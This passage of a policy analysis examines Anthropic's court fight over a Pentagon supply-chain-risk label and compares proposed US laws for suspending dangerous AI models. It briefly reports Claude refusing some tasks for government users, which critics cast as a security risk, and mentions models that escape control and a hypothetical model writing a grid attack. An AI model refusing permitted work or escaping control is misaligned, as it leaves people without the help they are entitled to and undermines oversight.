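Anthropic lost some business before any court ruled. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about the government's actions. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A smaller developer might have run out of customers or money before the case ended.

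The company continued to cooperate with the government after suing, however. In April, with both cases under way, Amodei held talks with senior White House officials about uses for Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model. A developer can probably sue officials and still work with them if they badly want its product, but few other developers could count on the same treatment.

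### The case for deference

Judges have good reasons to be cautious in national security cases. They see only part of the intelligence that officials see, and they can't easily predict how a weapon or a model will behave in combat. Their mistakes may also be hard to reverse, because soldiers may die if a system refuses an instruction at the wrong moment, whereas a company that wrongly loses a contract can recover.

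Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to this operational uncertainty. Two of the three appeals judges were sympathetic to that concern at the May hearing. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

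The majority's two main examples of the risk were Claude's refusal of some tasks for government users and a dispute over its use in a military operation overseas. Lin considered similar events and found them much less worrying. A refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned the department's use of Claude in a comment to one of its software vendors, but Amodei had told the department that the company did not object.

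The D.C. Circuit argues persuasively that the Pentagon is free to choose tools it trusts, which Anthropic has never disputed, but its reading of the statute is less convincing. A supplier that writes its restrictions into a contract is very different from a saboteur who hides them in code, even if both leave the customer with a product that won't do everything the customer wants. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

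Courts also need to limit their deference on security. If they accepted a simple loss of trust as a security reason, officials could punish almost any critic who sells to the government. At the July hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

The appeals ruling is discouraging for anyone hoping to challenge an export letter. Anthropic had a statutory right to judicial review and a substantial public record, and it still lost. A company challenging BIS would have neither at the start, and some of the evidence against it might be classified.

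### Where the two cases stand

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He noted that the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

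For now, the statute that the D.C. Circuit considered lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Lin's order still blocks the other designation and Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, and it still bars agencies from enforcing Trump's directive. The government appealed her preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which paused the appeal to wait for the ruling in Washington. The appeal was still open in October.

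Congress may settle part of the dispute first. A defense bill under consideration in July would bar the Pentagon from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *dispatch from anthropic v department of war summary judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of the hearing.

Contractors have two detailed public decisions but no clear rule. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling increased contractors' uncertainty. A software company that refuses a term in its next Pentagon contract cannot tell from the two opinions whether its refusal would be treated as ordinary negotiation or as a security risk.

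## Whether legislation should replace these arrangements

The two court rulings on Anthropic left contractors uncertain, partly because Congress wrote neither of the statutes at issue with AI models in mind. Congress could pass a law on when the government may stop a model. Several proposals circulated in 2026, but none had become law by early December. They differ most on whether an official or a judge should decide. Some people would rather keep the present arrangements, and there is a respectable scholarly argument for doing so.

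### The defense of threats and agreements

In *Agency Threats* (2011), Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, argued that threatening a company instead of making a rule or deciding a case can be useful for an agency when an industry is changing rapidly and the facts are unclear, as they often are soon after a new technology is invented. Most legal scholars dislike such threats. Wu thought informal methods were much harder to justify in a mature industry.

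Frontier AI fits the first description well. Experts disagreed about how dangerous Amazon's jailbreak was. If officials had responded with a rule, they would probably have finished writing it after Anthropic had replaced the model.

An agreement is also easier to correct than a statute. The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would cover models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of that computing power, the law would not cover the model until Congress amended it, whereas a developer and CAISI could change a testing agreement in an afternoon.

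Defenders of voluntary arrangements also expect companies to tell officials more when they cooperate by choice. The evidence is mixed, since OpenAI's answers to California's subpoenas and its voluntary disclosures to the EU's AI Office both left officials dissatisfied.

Wu's argument supports only part of the current system. Rapid change is a good reason to leave the technical standard open but not the procedure, because Congress can promise a developer written reasons within a week without predicting what models will do in 2028. Uncertainty does not justify much secrecy either, because an official can revise a public threat as easily as a private one.

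Brito (2014), responding to Wu, observed that agencies often choose informal methods to avoid executive review and other checks that slow them down. An agency with that motive would have no reason to stop using them once the technology stabilized.

The better argument for waiting is that if Congress requires audits before anyone knows how to do them well, companies may produce a lot of paperwork without improving safety much. In a June 2026 review of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the blueprint's most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that do not yet exist. This argument has less force against emergency powers, since an official can assess one alarming flaw without a general method for testing every model.

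### Fairness, precedent and outsiders

The first complaint from critics of governing by agreement is unequal treatment. R Street objected that officials used export controls selectively against a disfavored company and not against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which R Street said had the same weakness. The government's best answer is that it has to start with the most capable model, but it published no criteria, so OpenAI could not tell how capable its next model would have to be to receive the same letter.

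Favoritism is a related worry. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, pointed out that a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary had set off the June shutdown. He expects results under such a system to depend on which chief executives have direct access to which secretaries.

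A skeptic can reply that a statute would give the same politicians a stronger means of punishing critics. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would issue emergency orders and appoint the official who advises on them. This is a serious problem, and the bill only partly solves it. The Secretary would have to put the factual basis for an order in writing and send it to Congress, which would make it harder to punish a critic with an order than through informal pressure.

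Private settlements also leave no precedent. Legion LegalTech dropped its suit before a court decided whether export law covers a hosted model. Defenders of private arrangements can answer that a bad precedent is worse than none, and that Anthropic's litigation against the Pentagon produced two conflicting opinions. That is a serious objection to expecting quick clarity from courts. Still, a higher court or Congress can resolve a disagreement between published opinions, while it can do little about a private letter it hasn't seen.

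The last complaint comes from people who had no part in the talks. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) wrote that the United States had shown it could cut off access to AI "without meaningful recourse" for its allies. No government can consult every ally and hospital during an emergency, so some exclusion is unavoidable on the first day, but it is harder to defend in the third week. The FRONTIER Act would improve matters only slightly, because it gives a hearing only to the developer. Customers would have to wait for a final order and then show a court that the order had harmed them.

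### Designs for stopping a model

CEPA asked the administration who decides when a threat is serious enough, on what quality of evidence, and through what process. The proposals for a federal law differ considerably on these points.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. LawAI, a legal research institute, had called their earlier discussion draft the best attempt to design a federal framework. The bill places the heaviest duties on the biggest companies. Any developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report on the model by the day of its release and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and have revenue above $50 million would also need a public safety framework and an annual audit. Those that have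 spent $10 billion and have revenue above $5 billion would have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department and give it unredacted records.

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction or cyber weapon, certain harmful acts without human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

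Anthropic circulated a confidential draft of its own among lawmakers, and Politico published it on October 16. Its threshold is similar, but a judge would make the decision. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

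Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noticed that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The developer's lawyers could cite that omission, though a sensible judge would consider the harm anyway because the petition would be about it.

The draft's rules for evaluators look like a worse flaw. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected auditors to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

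Rasser would create a separate agency, with CAISI as its technical core. The agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release. If someone reported an acute threat later, it would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then order a temporary remedy. Its orders would lapse if it missed its deadlines. He also wants remedies milder than a shutdown. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring, while a dangerous ability with weak safeguards could justify limiting the model to approved users.

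| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Rasser's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, if Commerce petitions | A new review agency |
| On what standard? | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk on a similar scale, with the harm of blocking taken into account | A validated security finding, with a remedy in proportion to it |
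| How fast? | Immediately, for up to 45 days at first | Whenever the judge rules | A 72-hour review, then a temporary order; full written findings within 30 days |
| What appeal? | An agency hearing, then a court once the order is final | Presumably a higher court | Court review |
| Who evaluates models? | Licensed private evaluators, for the largest developers | Private evaluators that certify themselves | The agency, with accredited outsiders |

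Rasser's plan has the most appealing range of remedies but would also need the most staff. He wrote that CAISI had about 30 people and had received about $30 million in total since 2024, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. An agency that small would struggle to finish a 30-day review of every new model. It could easily become a bottleneck, and companies would then press officials for private exceptions.

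A stricter Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would require the Energy Department to run the tests. Developers above a computing threshold could not release a model without taking part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill would be much closer to a licensing system than anything the White House has set up.

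### A serious flaw on the third day

Suppose a developer releases a model on March 1, 2027. On March 4 a security company shows that, with the right prompts, the model will write a working attack on the control systems of a common type of electrical substation. No public source explains how to do this, and a successful attack could cause several billion dollars of damage. The developer thinks the attack would fail against real equipment and refuses to withdraw the model.

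Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act that day:

1. On March 4 the Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order. The developer should first get notice and a chance to fix the flaw, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too urgent. The order could be narrow, such as a ban on cybersecurity work for new accounts. It must describe the risk and state what would end the restriction.
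2. By March 7 the relevant committees of Congress receive a copy.
3. The developer asks for a hearing on March 5. It can see the information that the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary has to show that the evidence supports the order. A decision is due by April 4.
4. If the developer finishes a fix on March 12, it can ask the Secretary to lift the order and must get an answer by March 26.
5. After the hearing, the Secretary can issue a final order with full written findings. It lasts 90 days and is renewable only on fresh findings. The Secretary must publish it, with redactions, and the developer can challenge it in federal court in Washington.

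The developer therefore might not reach a judge for a month. Except on constitutional claims, the bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final order exists, so a Secretary who let the provisional order lapse would avoid review. The dispute over Fable 5 lasted only 18 days, so Anthropic might not have had court review under the bill, but it would have had a written explanation and a stated way to end the order, both of which it lacked in June.

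Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay online while the Commerce Department prepared its case. If the developer's evaluator considered the risk imminent, it would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department would then ask a judge to block the model. Federal judges can act within hours in an emergency, but here the judge would have to resolve a dispute about substation software without deferring to the government's engineers. A cautious judge might want testimony from both sides first, and an attacker could use the model in the meantime.

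The FRONTIER Act could keep a harmless model offline for 45 days, while Anthropic's draft could leave a dangerous one available for days. When the danger is catastrophic, leaving the model available is the worse mistake, so it makes sense to let an official act before a judge reviews the decision. But 45 days is a long time to wait for that review. A restraining order that a federal court issues without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days unless the court extends it. Congress could give the Secretary the same 14 days and require a judge's approval after that.

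Amazon's jailbreak would probably have met neither test, at least if Anthropic was right that it exposed only minor, known flaws. The FRONTIER Act might still not have prevented the June order. Its emergency procedure would be the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other attempt. But Lutnick cited a different danger in his letter, that the models might reach foreign military intelligence services. A future Secretary could word an export letter the same way and argue that the new law did not apply. The pending Remote Access Security Act would make this easier by giving BIS clearer power over remote use.

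Anthropic's draft would close that gap more firmly by barring every other agency and official from suspending a model. The company understandably wanted this after the events of June. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quoted, thought Anthropic worried more about rules aimed at itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. That worry is reasonable, but a bill that protects a developer from arbitrary suspensions can also prevent justified ones.

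### Anthropic's change of emphasis

In June Anthropic asked governments for much tougher regulation. Its framework, Anthropic (2026), called for mandatory testing of the most capable models for catastrophic risks, outside evaluators and continuing disclosure. Quartz (2026) quoted the company as saying it was time for "more serious and binding regulation of AI". The company also wanted state rules to stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's proposal.

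The October draft partly fits this, since it includes outside evaluators and a way to block a model. But it would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting while leaving the evaluators unlicensed, which is hard to call equally rigorous. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After several days of criticism, the company conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

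Hashim, one of the draft's harshest critics, still preferred it to the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and the risks of using AI to automate AI research. After the summer's break-ins, Congress should borrow those parts of the draft.

### Duties that states have already enacted

State legislatures have moved faster than Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to have safety frameworks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

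Both laws mostly turn existing promises into legal duties, and neither lets a state official block a model. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying it would formalize practices that many frontier developers already followed. This gives Wu some support, because legislators could copy practices that had been tested during the voluntary stage. The approach is also limited, since a law modeled on industry practice will not require much that the industry isn't already doing.

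Stricter state proposals have generally failed, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

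The surviving state laws may not last either. President Trump has ordered officials to identify state AI laws to challenge, and Axios considered the California and New York laws the most likely first targets. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would also displace them, along with a similar Illinois law.

That would be a fair exchange if the federal duties were at least as strong, and several of them are. The bill matches New York's deadline for reporting incidents and shortens California's, and each day of a violation could cost a developer another $1 million. Attorneys general who opt in could receive the reports and sue. But states could not add new duties in these areas when the technology changed. If Congress then took years to revise its own law, outdated rules would stay in force, as defenders of agreements fear. An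 expiration date for the ban on state laws would reduce this risk.

### Prospects in Congress and Britain's choice

The FRONTIER Act has not advanced far. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced. Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, pushed in August for a September committee vote and for new language on containing models. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17.

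The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. If it expires, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought Democratic control could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. But Trump could veto a bill, and an override needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so Democrats would need many Republican votes.

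A parliamentary committee asked for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026, but the British government has chosen to seek an international agreement first. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before any bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

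Burnham's order of priorities has some logic. Most of the leading developers are American, and one of them could respond to an unusual British rule by launching its model in Britain later or not at all. Common principles would make such a response less tempting. However, the broad promises Britain obtained at Bletchley Park and in Seoul did not stop the White House from asking two companies to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute.

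Parliament could give the institute a legal right to test by requiring developers to submit their most capable models before selling them in Britain. It would not need the G20's agreement. The White House could still ask an American company to wait, but the company would then have to delay its British launch.
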